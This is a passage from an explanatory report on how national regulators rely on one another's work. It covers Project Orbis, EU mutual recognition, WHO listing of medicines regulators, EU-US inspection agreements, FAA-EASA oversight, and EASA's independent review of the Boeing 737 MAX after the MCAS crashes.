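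More agreement among regulators wouldn't necessarily be a good sign, because regulators that work this closely together are more likely to make the same mistake, as in a concurrent validation of an aircraft. But Skerritt and colleagues point out that the collaboration gives medium-sized regulators access to the FDA's large staff of cancer specialists, whom few of them could afford to hire.

It is unclear whether Orbis picks better drugs. Jenei and colleagues found that Orbis drugs extended life by a median of 4.1 months, compared with 2.7 months for other cancer drugs that the FDA approved in the same period. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded the outcomes were no different. But only 20 Orbis drugs and 45 others had survival data, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* cites a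 more recent study that found greater benefit from Orbis drugs.

### The EU's mutual recognition procedure

In the first three arrangements, a regulator that is unconvinced can say no. In the EU's mutual recognition procedure, it usually can't.

The mutual recognition procedure is for a company that already has a marketing authorization in one EU member state and wants to sell the same medicine in others. New cancer drugs and many other novel medicines have to go to the EMA for an EU-wide authorization, so mutual recognition mostly covers generics and older substances.

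Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, sets out the steps for mutual recognition. The company submits an identical file in every country it has chosen. The state that first approved the medicine, known as the reference member state, has 90 days to write or update its assessment report. It sends the others this report and the approved information for doctors and patients. They then have 90 days to accept these documents, and another 30 to issue their own authorizations. If no state has approved the medicine yet, the company can use a similar procedure in which one state writes a draft report for the rest.

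The other states have 90 days to read the file and ask questions. They can refuse only by showing a "potential serious risk to public health", and they must explain their reasons in detail. The European Commission's guidance defines such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. Under the guidance, the term also covers medicines with no sound evidence that they work and generics that may not match the original.

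If a state does object, the dispute goes through up to three stages:

1. A coordination group with members from every state has 60 days to find an agreement. The company can present its case.
2. If the group fails, the EMA's committee on human medicines has 60 days to give an opinion, though it can pause the clock while the company prepares its explanations.
3. The European Commission makes a decision that binds all the states involved, which have 30 days to comply.

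The decision also binds the reference member state, so a company that asks for recognition in a second country can lose its authorization in the first. While the decision is pending, states that have already accepted the assessment can authorize the medicine at the company's request.

EU rules give member states few grounds to refuse to recognize each other's approvals of medicines. When Britain was still a member, it refused to recognize Denmark's approval of a version of the antidepressant paroxetine made by the Dutch company Synthon. The drug contained a different salt from the original, so under British policy it could not count as a copy. In *Synthon* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain had no right to reopen the question of whether the drug was a copy, and that a state could refuse recognition only because of a risk to public health. The court also found the breach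 serious enough for the company to claim damages.

The EU's mutual recognition procedure is the closest of the four to full recognition, and it depends on institutions that don't exist outside the EU. The member states share medicines law, an arbitrator whose decisions they have to follow, and a court that can fine them. The MHRA and the FDA share none of these. Since Brexit, Britain has accepted approvals from the procedure as reference approvals, but it no longer takes part in the discussions that lead to them.

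One weakness is that the company picks the reference member state, so it could choose a regulator it expects to be quick or lenient. The other states would have to accept the result unless they could show a serious risk. The threat of arbitration limits this, because any of them can force the whole group to re-examine the evidence. Companies can also choose a state for good reasons, such as its experience with that type of medicine.

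### Slow reviews and late applications

Patients in Switzerland who need an American cancer drug wait first for the company to apply there and then for Swissmedic to review the application. Reliance is meant to shorten the review, but the time Project Orbis seems to save comes mostly from earlier applications.

Zosso-Pavic and colleagues compared 31 Orbis applications with 41 other cancer applications. Companies applied to Swissmedic a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA with Orbis, compared with 168 days without it. The median Swiss review took 235.5 days with Orbis and 314 without it. The gap before the Swiss application was therefore 135 days shorter with Orbis, and the review was 78.5 days shorter. Medians don't add up exactly, but roughly five-eighths of the improvement came before the Swiss review began.

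The same pattern is stronger in other countries, according to figures that Skerritt and colleagues take from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science. The figures also cover the Access Consortium, in which Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK share work. One regulator typically reviews each technical part of the file, the others check its report, and then each country makes its own decision. The table shows how much shorter or longer median times were for drugs in each program than for drugs outside it (for Orbis, other cancer drugs).

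| Country | Orbis: gap before applying | Orbis: review | Access: gap before applying | Access: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days shorter | 23 days longer | 374 days shorter | 27 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days shorter | 77 days shorter | 272 days shorter | 5 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 233 days shorter | 120 days shorter | 257 days shorter | 102 days shorter |
| Singapore | 39 days shorter | 94 days shorter | 347 days shorter | 86 days shorter |
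| Brazil | 90 days shorter | 50 days longer | Not a member | Not a member |
| Israel | 75 days shorter | 2 days longer | Not a member | Not a member |

Australia's regulator took slightly longer to review Orbis drugs than other cancer drugs, but patients could still have gained access about a year earlier because companies applied so much sooner. In Singapore, most of the time saved under Orbis came from faster reviews.

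It makes sense that joint programs would have this effect. A company normally files first in the United States and Europe, where it expects to earn the most, and in smaller markets later. Access requires the same file for every country apart from the local module, so companies have a reason to send it to all of them at once. The UK's recognition procedure can't encourage simultaneous filing, because a company can apply only after another regulator has approved the medicine. Its 60 days are added to the time the first review took and the time the company then waited to apply.

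These comparisons probably overstate what the programs achieve. The FDA considers the drugs in Orbis important, and a company that agrees to take part may already have been planning to apply everywhere early. The FDA's own reviews were also faster for Orbis drugs, at 215 days compared with 240, even though coordinating the program gives it extra work. Skerritt and colleagues attribute the faster reviews to priority review. Other regulators might also have reviewed these drugs faster without Orbis.

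Some of the early gains have not lasted. *Project Orbis: Does Regulatory Acceleration Translate to Faster Global Patient Access?* reports that the program cut the median delay between American and Canadian approval by 175 days. But Jenei and colleagues found that the median delay for Orbis drugs in Canada grew from 49 days in 2020 to 235 in 2023. In the UK it fell from 178 days in 2021 to 145 in 2023. The growth of Type C applications, which start after the FDA has finished its review, may explain part of the Canadian increase.

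Companies do not submit some drugs to some regulators, so there is no review to speed up. Canada took part in 58 of the 81 Orbis approvals that Jenei and colleagues studied, and the UK in only 18, partly because it joined later. The UK's new procedure has not clearly attracted more new medicines either. The MHRA approved 921 products in 2025/26, up from 859 the year before, but the number of new medicines among them fell from 54 to 39. One year's drop may mean little, since the number of new drugs varies from year to year everywhere.

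Approval doesn't always get a drug to patients either. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether the health service should pay for a drug. For Orbis drugs, NICE's recommendation came a median of 208 days after the MHRA's approval, longer than the 172 days between the American and British approvals. By the time of the study, only six of the 18 drugs that the UK had approved through Orbis were routinely available in England, though five more had temporary funding. In Canada, public plans had agreed to cover 42 of 58.

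One reason was the price, a median of $20,000 a month before discounts. Another was the thin evidence behind some of the approvals. NICE turned down lorlatinib, a lung cancer drug, partly because the trial did not reflect how English doctors treat the disease. The medicines regulators had accepted the same trial, but NICE had to decide whether the drug was worth its cost to English patients, and it could not settle that from an American review.

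Some governments are trying to shorten this last stage. The MHRA and NICE have started an aligned process that the MHRA expects to bring medicines to patients three to six months sooner. Ontario began a program in 2026 to speed up public funding for high-priority cancer drugs.

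## How regulators decide whom to trust and keep checking

Zambia's medicines regulator approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, on November 4, 2025, after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe's regulator took 18. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), both could decide this quickly because they used the work of a regulator that WHO lists as trustworthy. Twelve days is too short to also judge the earlier reviewers' competence, so someone has to do that beforehand.

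### WHO's four maturity levels

WHO rates medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which replaced all its earlier assessment tools in 2016 (Devex, *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*). The tool divides a regulator's work into functions, such as authorizing medicines, inspecting factories, running a testing laboratory and following up reports of side effects. Each function has a set of indicators, and assessors score how fully the regulator has implemented each one. The scores place the whole regulatory system at one of four levels.

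| Maturity level | What WHO means by it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | The system is still developing and performs essential functions only in part |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

WHO's member states have made level 3 the target for medicines and vaccines. WHO estimated in a later revision of its policy on listing regulators (WHO, 2021) that about two in three national regulators had not reached level 3 in 2025. allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026) reports that Mozambique reached it in August 2026, becoming the tenth African country to do so.

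Each level applies to a specific scope. Mozambique's covers medicines and imported vaccines. Indonesia's regulator reached level 3 in 2019 for a country that produces vaccines, which is harder because the regulator must also oversee the factories.

### From a maturity level to a WHO listing

Level 3 means that a regulator has a working system. A regulator that wants others to rely on it can then ask, through its government, to become a WHO-Listed Authority. It needs level 3 overall and must meet the relevant level 4 indicators for every function and type of product it wants listed.

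WHO next evaluates the regulator's performance, looking at the work it has produced and whether it has consistently followed international standards. An advisory committee reviews the results and recommends whether to list the regulator. The first listing lasts five years. If WHO renews it, the listing no longer expires, and WHO monitors the regulator according to risk.

A regulator can't be listed for a function that it leaves entirely to others, though it may still rely on them in a targeted way. This rule should help prevent long chains of reliance, because a listed regulator must be able to do the work itself.

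WHO's evaluation of Indonesia's food and drug authority took almost two years. The agency applied in March 2024, scored itself against WHO's indicators and sent in the evidence, which WHO reviewed remotely. In August 2025 WHO spent a week in the country looking at how the agency monitors side effects and inspects clinical trials. That autumn it examined how the agency had assessed a set of vaccine applications that WHO had chosen, so the agency couldn't offer only its best work.

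WHO itself practised reliance for other parts of the evaluation. According to its *Performance Evaluation Report*, it did not evaluate the agency's factory inspections because Indonesia belongs to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an association of national inspectorates. It also did not evaluate the agency's laboratory, which already tests vaccines for WHO under contract.

In December 2025 the committee recommended listing the agency for five functions, all for vaccines. These included factory inspection and laboratory testing, although WHO had not done a new evaluation of either. The committee left out side-effect monitoring and clinical trials, the subjects of the August visit, and the report doesn't explain why. The agency may have fallen short in those areas, which would mean the test is more than a formality, but a foreign regulator reading the report would want to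 know the reason.

### Why WHO dropped "stringent regulatory authority"

Before WHO had a list based on evaluations, organizations that buy medicines for poorer countries looked for products approved by a "stringent regulatory authority". The Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, first published a definition of the term in 2008, based on ICH membership.

ICH had never set out to judge whether its members were good regulators, so the label was weak evidence of their performance. It also covered everything a regulator did, from approving new vaccines to checking generic tablets, and it favored the wealthy countries that had founded ICH.

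The definition of a "stringent" regulator, which relied on ICH membership, became unworkable once ICH opened its membership to regulators everywhere on October 23, 2015, because a regulator could then have qualified just by joining. In 2017 WHO's experts adopted an interim definition that counted only membership from before that date. This stopped regulators from gaining the label just by joining, but those that had improved since 2015 could not earn it either.

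WHO introduced the listing to replace the label with something "more transparent, robust and equitable". With the addition of Australia and Indonesia in December 2025, the list grew to 41 authorities in 39 countries, according to WHO (2025). They are the 30 countries of the European medicines network, which consists of the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and these nine:

- Australia
- Canada
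- Indonesia
- Japan
- Singapore
- South Korea
- Switzerland
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

Every regulator that held the old label has moved to the new list. Only Indonesia, Singapore and South Korea are new among the 39 countries, so the list has not yet changed much about which regulators others trust. It does give more detail about what each regulator is listed for. The July 2025 version (WHO, 2025) lists the FDA for every function but omits market surveillance for Britain's MHRA. WHO lets each user decide how to use the list.

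The evaluation of medical device regulators is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 WHO (2026) published a transitional list of 12 device regulators, including those of Brazil, China and Russia. It drew the list from regulators it already recognized and from the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). For now, WHO is again using membership of a group as a proxy for performance. The list will expire five years after WHO publishes guidance on how it will evaluate device regulators.

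### How the EU and the United States accepted each other's factory inspections

The EU and the United States checked each other directly, in two attempts. In 1998 they signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories but never fully carried it out. They tried joint pilot projects over the following years and rewrote the pharmaceutical part of the agreement in 2017.

The EU and the US assessed each inspectorate before recognising it. Teams from both sides audited each other's systems, according to GaBI Online's *Two more countries added to EU-US mutual recognition agreement* (2019). The EU had only the FDA to assess, and in June 2017 it confirmed that the agency had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 member states, which took five years, according to Agence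 Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

The FDA recognized EU countries as it finished assessing them, rather than waiting until it had assessed the whole EU. It began on November 1, 2017, with Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to *EU-FDA mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (Health and Food Safety e-news). EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates for countries recognized later.

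| Date of FDA recognition | Countries added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2017 | The first eight | 8 |
| March 1, 2018 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania | 12 |
| June 1, 2018 | Ireland, Lithuania | 14 |
| September 14, 2018 | Portugal | 15 |
| November 16, 2018 | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Latvia | 19 |
| November 28, 2018 | Estonia | 20 |
| February 7, 2019 | Poland, Slovenia | 22 |
| April 29, 2019 | Bulgaria, Cyprus | 24 |
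| June 10, 2019 | Luxembourg, the Netherlands | 26 |
| June 26, 2019 | Germany | 27 |
| July 11, 2019 | Slovakia | 28 |

The FDA finished its assessments four days before the deadline. The order in which it recognized countries had little to do with their size, since it recognized Malta almost 20 months before Germany. During those months it could use Maltese inspectors' reports on factories in Malta, but not yet German inspectors' reports on factories in Germany. Both inspectorates worked under the same EU law, but the FDA was assessing how each one applied it.

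The two sides later extended the agreement to veterinary medicines, and the FDA again assessed each country separately. It recognized 16 member states in May 2023, had reached 25 by September 2025 and completed the assessments on May 29, 2026. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, though the two sides can decide to add them. It also excludes gene and cell therapies for now.

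Since October 1, 2025, following a pilot program, EU countries have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world. This is voluntary. A national authority assesses the risk in each case and may then postpone an inspection it would normally carry out before approving a medicine. The extension could matter a good deal, because both the FDA and an EU authority might otherwise inspect a factory in India that supplies both markets.

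Each side kept the power to send inspectors to a factory in the other's territory at any time, although it is supposed to do so only in exceptional cases.

#### What the agreement has saved

The easiest saving to see is in the testing of imported batches. EU law normally requires importers to retest each batch of a medicine on arrival. Since July 11, 2019, when the FDA recognized Slovakia, importers have been able to skip this retesting for human medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch comes with a manufacturer's certificate. Importers of veterinary medicines got the same exemption in May 2026.

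It is much less clear how many inspections the agreement has avoided. Belgium's regulator, FAMHP, said in 2019 in *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* that the two sides would avoid duplicate work. But EMA's 2026 account, which covers almost nine years of the agreement, gives no figure. A fair count would have to estimate how many foreign inspections each side would have carried out without the agreement. Without such a count, it's hard to say whether five years of assessments were worth the effort.

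### How the FAA and EASA check each other afterward

The FAA and EASA start from the position that their systems are compatible enough for each to rely on the other, and their procedures include several ways to check that this is still true.

The agencies sample each other's work every year. For approvals that need no application, such as repair designs, the agency that issued them has to supply a list. The other agency picks what the procedures call "an appropriate number" and asks for the data behind them. The procedures set no minimum, so an agency short of staff could check very few.

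Basic projects get a certificate without a technical review but can be desk-audited afterward. EASA, for example, can pull the file on an American seat modification and check whether the FAA was right to classify it as Basic. It does this in its own offices and needs the FAA only if it wants the complete application. The agencies also sample each other's oversight of factories and present the results to their joint Certification Oversight Board once a year.

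The board can also let each agency send observers to the other's internal audits. This may be the most revealing check, because observers see what the auditors look for and what they let pass. But the board consists of managers from both agencies, so an agency that did not want observers would presumably have a say in the decision.

Each agency must also tell the other about significant changes to its own system. For the FAA and EASA, these include changes in legal responsibilities, key personnel, technical training and the work each agency delegates to industry. The other agency can then ask for a meeting to consider whether the procedures need amending. For example, if the FAA let manufacturers' staff approve a new kind of finding, EASA could ask whether it should still accept that finding without review.

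Audit results can lead to staff training, revised procedures or new Safety Emphasis Items, but the agencies don't normally use them to reopen a certificate.

The performance measures that the agencies must keep are mostly about speed and effort, such as approval times and working hours. They also include the number of formal issue papers that the importing agency raises on a new design. The board reviews the measures every year, but none of them counts defects that the first agency missed, so an agency that stopped looking for such defects would still do very well on all of them.

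### What an audit can miss

The medicines and aviation methods differ mainly in when the checking happens and how close it gets to the regulator's actual judgments.

| | WHO listing | FAA–EASA procedures |
|---|---|---|
| When most checking happens | Before others rely on the regulator | While the agencies rely on each other |
| Who checks | WHO, on behalf of many regulators | The partner that relies on the work |
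| What the checkers mostly look at | Laws, staff, procedures and consistency with international standards | Whether sampled approvals followed the agreed procedures |
| How close they get to a judgment about a product | They read a sample of application files | They can ask for the data behind a sampled approval |

Procedures are worth checking because a regulator with no written method for assessing a vaccine, or no one qualified to do it, will probably do it badly. But a regulator with qualified staff and complete files can still approve a dangerous product if its reviewers all accept the same wrong assumption, and an auditor who shares that assumption will find nothing wrong with the file.

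Samples also often miss rare mistakes. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 designs have a serious defect. A good regulator that misses 10 percent of the defective designs approves 2 of them, along with the 980 sound ones. A poor regulator that misses 30 percent approves 6. If a partner audits 50 approvals at random, and its auditors recognize every defect in the designs they check, the audit will still find nothing wrong about 90 percent of the time at the good regulator and about 73 percent of the time at the poor one. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of which kind of regulator the partner is dealing with.

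A more direct test would be to give both regulators 20 files with known defects. On average the good one would catch 18 and the poor one 14. Such a test would be expensive, and reviewers might try harder if they suspected they were being tested. The defects would also have to be realistic, which is difficult because the test's designers can only include problems they have thought of. WHO comes closest when it picks application files and checks how the regulator assessed them, but nobody has planted defects in those files.

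Partners could also learn from what happens after approval. If a regulator had to restrict many products soon after approving them, or if other countries kept finding the problems first, its partners would have reason to worry. This evidence arrives late, and it is hard to interpret because a regulator that is good at finding problems will also issue more warnings. It would still usefully add to the FAA and EASA's measures, since it concerns the safety of the products themselves.

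### When a trusted regulator changes

An assessment describes a regulator as it was at the time. WHO first listed the FDA in May 2024. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and factory inspectors. In May 2025 the FDA's leaders said they would generally want new randomized trials before approving Covid-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65.

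The two changes raise different problems for a foreign regulator. Losing staff could make the FDA slower or more likely to miss something, even if its reviewers keep their jobs, because they depend on colleagues who handle data, travel and records. A change in vaccine policy may make the FDA's decisions less useful abroad without affecting the quality of its reviews. A country that weighs a vaccine's benefits differently could trust the FDA's analysis of the data and still disagree with its conclusion.

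After the FDA's job cuts began, authorities abroad formally increased their reliance on it. WHO kept the agency on its July 2025 list for all functions, with renewal due in June 2029. In October 2025, six months after the cuts began, the EU started accepting FDA inspections done outside the United States. In 2026 Japan joined Project Orbis, and the MHRA said it was working toward easier approval in both directions between the UK and the United States.

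The FDA's partners may have had concerns despite these decisions. The EU's extension followed a pilot, so officials had probably begun planning it before the cuts. Partners may also have kept relying on the FDA because they had no good substitute for its large staff of specialists. Still, an agency that seriously doubted FDA inspections probably wouldn't have started using more of them.

A regulator that does lose confidence in a partner has several ways to reduce its reliance without ending it:

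- It can reduce reliance on one subject. EASA can add a Safety Emphasis Item, so that it may review that subject on future American aircraft.
- It can do more in individual cases. An EU authority can decide not to use a particular FDA inspection and send its own inspectors.
- It can stop relying on one function. WHO's policy provides for re-evaluation if events raise enough concern, and the re-evaluation concentrates on the issue in question. WHO can also remove a regulator from the list, and it then publishes its reasons.
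- It can suspend acceptance altogether. Under the US–EU aviation agreement, either side can do this for disputed findings on 30 days' notice if talks fail.

EASA used its power to look more closely at American designs after the 737 MAX crashes, and it could do so because it employed engineers who could take over some of the work. A small medicines regulator that relies on the FDA because it has no cancer specialists can't start reviewing cancer drugs itself when it becomes worried. Its realistic choices are to wait for a second opinion, perhaps from the EMA, or to accept a decision it no longer fully trusts. It would be better off arranging access to a second regulator's reports before it needs them.

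A regulator that relies on another may also have trouble finding out that something has changed. The FAA and EASA have promised to tell each other about changes, but a regulator that consults WHO's list depends on WHO to notice them. WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, which its director called a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, so it is uncertain how much the FDA would help WHO with a re-evaluation.

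## The 737 MAX and the return of independent review

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. By March 2019 two had crashed, killing 346 people, and EASA no longer accepted the FAA's judgment of the design. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, then spent more than 20 months reviewing it.

### What MCAS did

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing gave it larger, more fuel-efficient engines, which tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

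The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them. A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes what happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right read 15.3. The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands, and the aircraft crashed after about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had also triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board.

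Another crew had encountered the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before. After three automatic nose-down movements, they switched off the stabilizer's electric trim and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that any crew would react roughly this way. It therefore rated an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, so it could do a less rigorous analysis. But pilots lacked adequate training on MCAS, and the faulty sensor set off several alarms at once. The FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, didn't correct the assumption.

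### What EASA reviewed the first time

Boeing applied to both agencies in June 2012, so EASA could ask questions while the design was still changing. Under Revision 5 of the procedures, EASA concentrated on differences between American and European rules, on areas where showing compliance raised new problems, and on the main novelties that others had pointed out to it. The appendix to its 2021 report names these subjects:

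- the installation of the new engines
- the wing spoilers, which now worked by electronic signals instead of mechanical links
- the new cockpit displays
- what happens when airspeed readings are wrong or unreliable
- cybersecurity
- the rules on electrical wiring
- damage from a failed wheel or tire

MCAS isn't among them. When EASA began investigating it in 2019, the agency had to start from "very basic principles", so it had evidently left MCAS to the FAA. EASA says this was because nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as a novel or critical function.

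That may well be true, but it also puts the blame elsewhere, and EASA's reviews of two other subjects suggest it is incomplete. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor eventually leads pilots to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. EASA had looked at unreliable airspeed before 2017, but when it tested the checklist in a simulator after the crashes, it found the workload excessive. It had also looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules, and later found that the wires controlling the stabilizer didn't comply with them. EASA's specialists therefore knew about both subjects, although they may have concentrated on other parts of the aircraft, since the report doesn't say which failures or wires they examined the first time.

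The Changed Product Rule also limited how much of the aircraft the agencies had to re-examine. Boeing amended the older 737's type certificate instead of applying for a new one, and the rule lets a manufacturer keep some existing parts to the standards that applied when it introduced them. The MAX, for example, kept the 737's old system of separate warnings, whereas the latest standard would have led to a centralized one. On each accident flight, a single bad sensor set off several warnings, and the pilots had to work out the common cause themselves. Because the FAA and EASA had harmonized their approach to changed products, comparing their rules would not have revealed the weakness.

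In October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, EASA validated the next model, the MAX 9, drawing on its work on the MAX 8. Reusing earlier work normally makes sense, but here it carried the same gap into a second approval.

### The groundings

EASA followed the FAA's lead after the Lion Air crash. In an emergency order on November 7, 2018, the FAA warned that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and required airlines to add instructions for handling them to the flight manual. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day.

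After the Ethiopian crash on March 10, 2019, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA.

| Date | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| March 11 | China ordered airlines to stop flying the MAX 8, and Indonesia grounded it too. The FAA told regulators abroad that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, the sensors and pilot training, but let the aircraft keep flying |
| March 12 | Singapore, Australia and the UK acted, and EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe |
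| March 13 | Canada banned the aircraft from its airspace, and the FAA then grounded it |

The certificating authority normally acts first, because it knows the design best and has the most data. On March 12 the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the MAX. It grounded the plane the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data that linked the two flights.

The regulators that had already grounded the aircraft knew less about it than the FAA did. But they could ground it without explaining the crashes, as long as they had good reason to think that both might have had the same cause. If they were wrong, they could let it fly again within days. If they had waited for the FAA, they would have kept passengers flying on the advice of the agency whose approval of the aircraft was now in doubt.

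EASA's order covered foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU, and the FAA also banned foreign-registered MAX aircraft from US airspace. The D.C. Circuit had ruled against a similar American ban in the DC-10 case, but its reading of Article 33 doesn't bind EASA. The 2019 orders suggest regulators won't defer to each other's certificates when they think an aircraft might crash.

### What the joint review found

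While the MAX was grounded, the FAA let foreign regulators examine how it had certified the flight controls. They worked with US agencies on a panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the panel. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX.

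The review gave regulators that had relied on the FAA an unusual look at the work behind its approval of the MAX. They met for a total of four weeks between May and September 2019 and spent two weeks going through certification documents held by Boeing. But the FAA limited the review to the flight control system and said it would not use their work to decide when the MAX could fly again. The members didn't have to agree on their recommendations, so these are a collection of individual views.

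The members found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but it did not adequately address their cumulative effect, how systems affect one another, or how pilots respond. The members recommended that regulators look at every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

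Better methods for some of these problems already existed when the FAA certified the MAX. The review found that the FAA and Boeing had used some of them only partly or not at all, sometimes because the FAA's guidance was out of date. They also had not adequately considered some new uses of design features.

In his covering letter, Hart describes how MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive" one. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to counter the rise of the nose at low speed. Hart asks whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the consequences, but he doesn't say that it was. The question matters to EASA's complaint because, if the FAA's own specialists didn't fully understand how MCAS had changed, they could not have warned EASA, however carefully they followed the procedures.

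The finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule also shows a limit of the audits that regulators use to check each other. An auditor who checked only whether the FAA had applied this rule correctly would have found nothing wrong. Hart's letter similarly warns that as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

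### EASA's own review

On April 1, 2019, three weeks after the Ethiopian crash, EASA told the FAA that before letting the MAX fly again, it would approve Boeing's changes itself, checking both that they met the rules and that no feature made the aircraft unsafe. It would also review more widely the flight controls and everything connected to them, including the autopilot, displays, warnings and airspeed sensors. EASA wanted to find out whether the same kind of weakness existed anywhere else in what Boeing had changed.

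EASA first asked why the aircraft needed MCAS. In test flights, it confirmed that the MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall, but that the aircraft remained stable and could fly and land safely without it. Losing MCAS in flight would therefore not itself endanger the aircraft, so Boeing could change the software to stop dangerous nose-down commands automatically.

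The investigation then widened from MCAS to anything else that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, which led EASA to find a wiring problem. Wires carrying commands and power from the cockpit to the stabilizer ran together in a bundle, and a fault in the bundle could have moved the stabilizer even if MCAS was working correctly. Under the rules on wire separation, this design should not have passed the original certification. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

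EASA used simulators to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The tests of the unreliable-airspeed checklist led to a new version, which lets the crew pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker. This device vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and a faulty sensor can keep it shaking for the whole flight. When EASA's pilots tested combinations of failures, some results differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents.

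EASA also doubled the time it allowed for pilots to recognize some autopilot problems, from half a second to one second, which raised the minimum height for using the autopilot. It banned a type of high-precision approach in which the aircraft must follow a narrow path. Boeing had not run suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect such an approach, and EASA was not fully satisfied with the results of its own tests.

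EASA reached its own conclusions about the 737 MAX, and Patrick Ky, then its executive director, called the review an "entirely independent assessment", but the agency worked with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators throughout. For one type of failure, it relied partly on the other regulators' tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator, and it planned to finish that work after the aircraft returned to service. A regulator that has just lost confidence in its partner may still sensibly accept some shared work, as long as it chooses which parts.

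In its wider review, EASA found only a limited number of unsafe items and dealt with them by restricting how airlines could use the aircraft. It found more fault with Boeing's methods. EASA reviewed the hazard assessments for six systems and found nothing potentially unsafe, but it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. It concluded that the problems with how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". This may matter more than any single defect EASA found, because Boeing has many more designs to certify.

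EASA also got Boeing to agree to improve, in the longer term, how the aircraft handles angle-of-attack data, so that one bad sensor would cause less trouble for the crew. Boeing would build the improvement into the MAX 10, which was a future model at the time, and add it to aircraft already in service. Congress later wrote deadlines for similar changes into US law. The FAA certified the MAX 10 with an enhanced angle-of-attack system in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Newly certificated 737s must have the safety changes from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

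### Returning to service

The main Western regulators agreed on the repairs and differed mostly on what pilots could do with the repaired aircraft.

| Regulator | When it lifted its ban | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | November 18, 2020 | New flight-control and display software, separated wiring, revised checklists, simulator training, a sensor test and a test flight without passengers |
| Canada | January 20, 2021 | The same repairs, plus a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stick shaker |
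| EASA | January 27, 2021 | The same repairs and stick-shaker option, plus the ban on some high-precision approaches and a stricter height limit for the autopilot |
| China | December 2, 2021 | Its own directive on the modifications, once it had approved the design changes, pilots had proper training, and the findings on the crashes were clear |

Canada and EASA cleared the MAX to fly again 63 and 70 days after the FAA did. Most of the 20 months that the MAX was grounded in the United States therefore cannot be blamed on a second review abroad, since the FAA needed that time too. Brazil's regulator, which had worked on the changes with the other three, was ready to accept the FAA's terms within a week.

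China took more than a year longer than the FAA to clear the MAX to fly, and no Chinese airline carried passengers on one again until January 2023. Relations between the two governments were poor by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from technical concerns.

The FAA chose not to include the stick-shaker procedure in 2020. But the changes now due by 2029 include a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, which brings the United States closer to what Canada and Europe had wanted. Three regulators reviewed the same aircraft and one reached a different answer, which gave them a useful disagreement to work on. If EASA and Canada had just recognized the FAA's decision to lift the ban, airlines outside the United States would not have had the procedure either.

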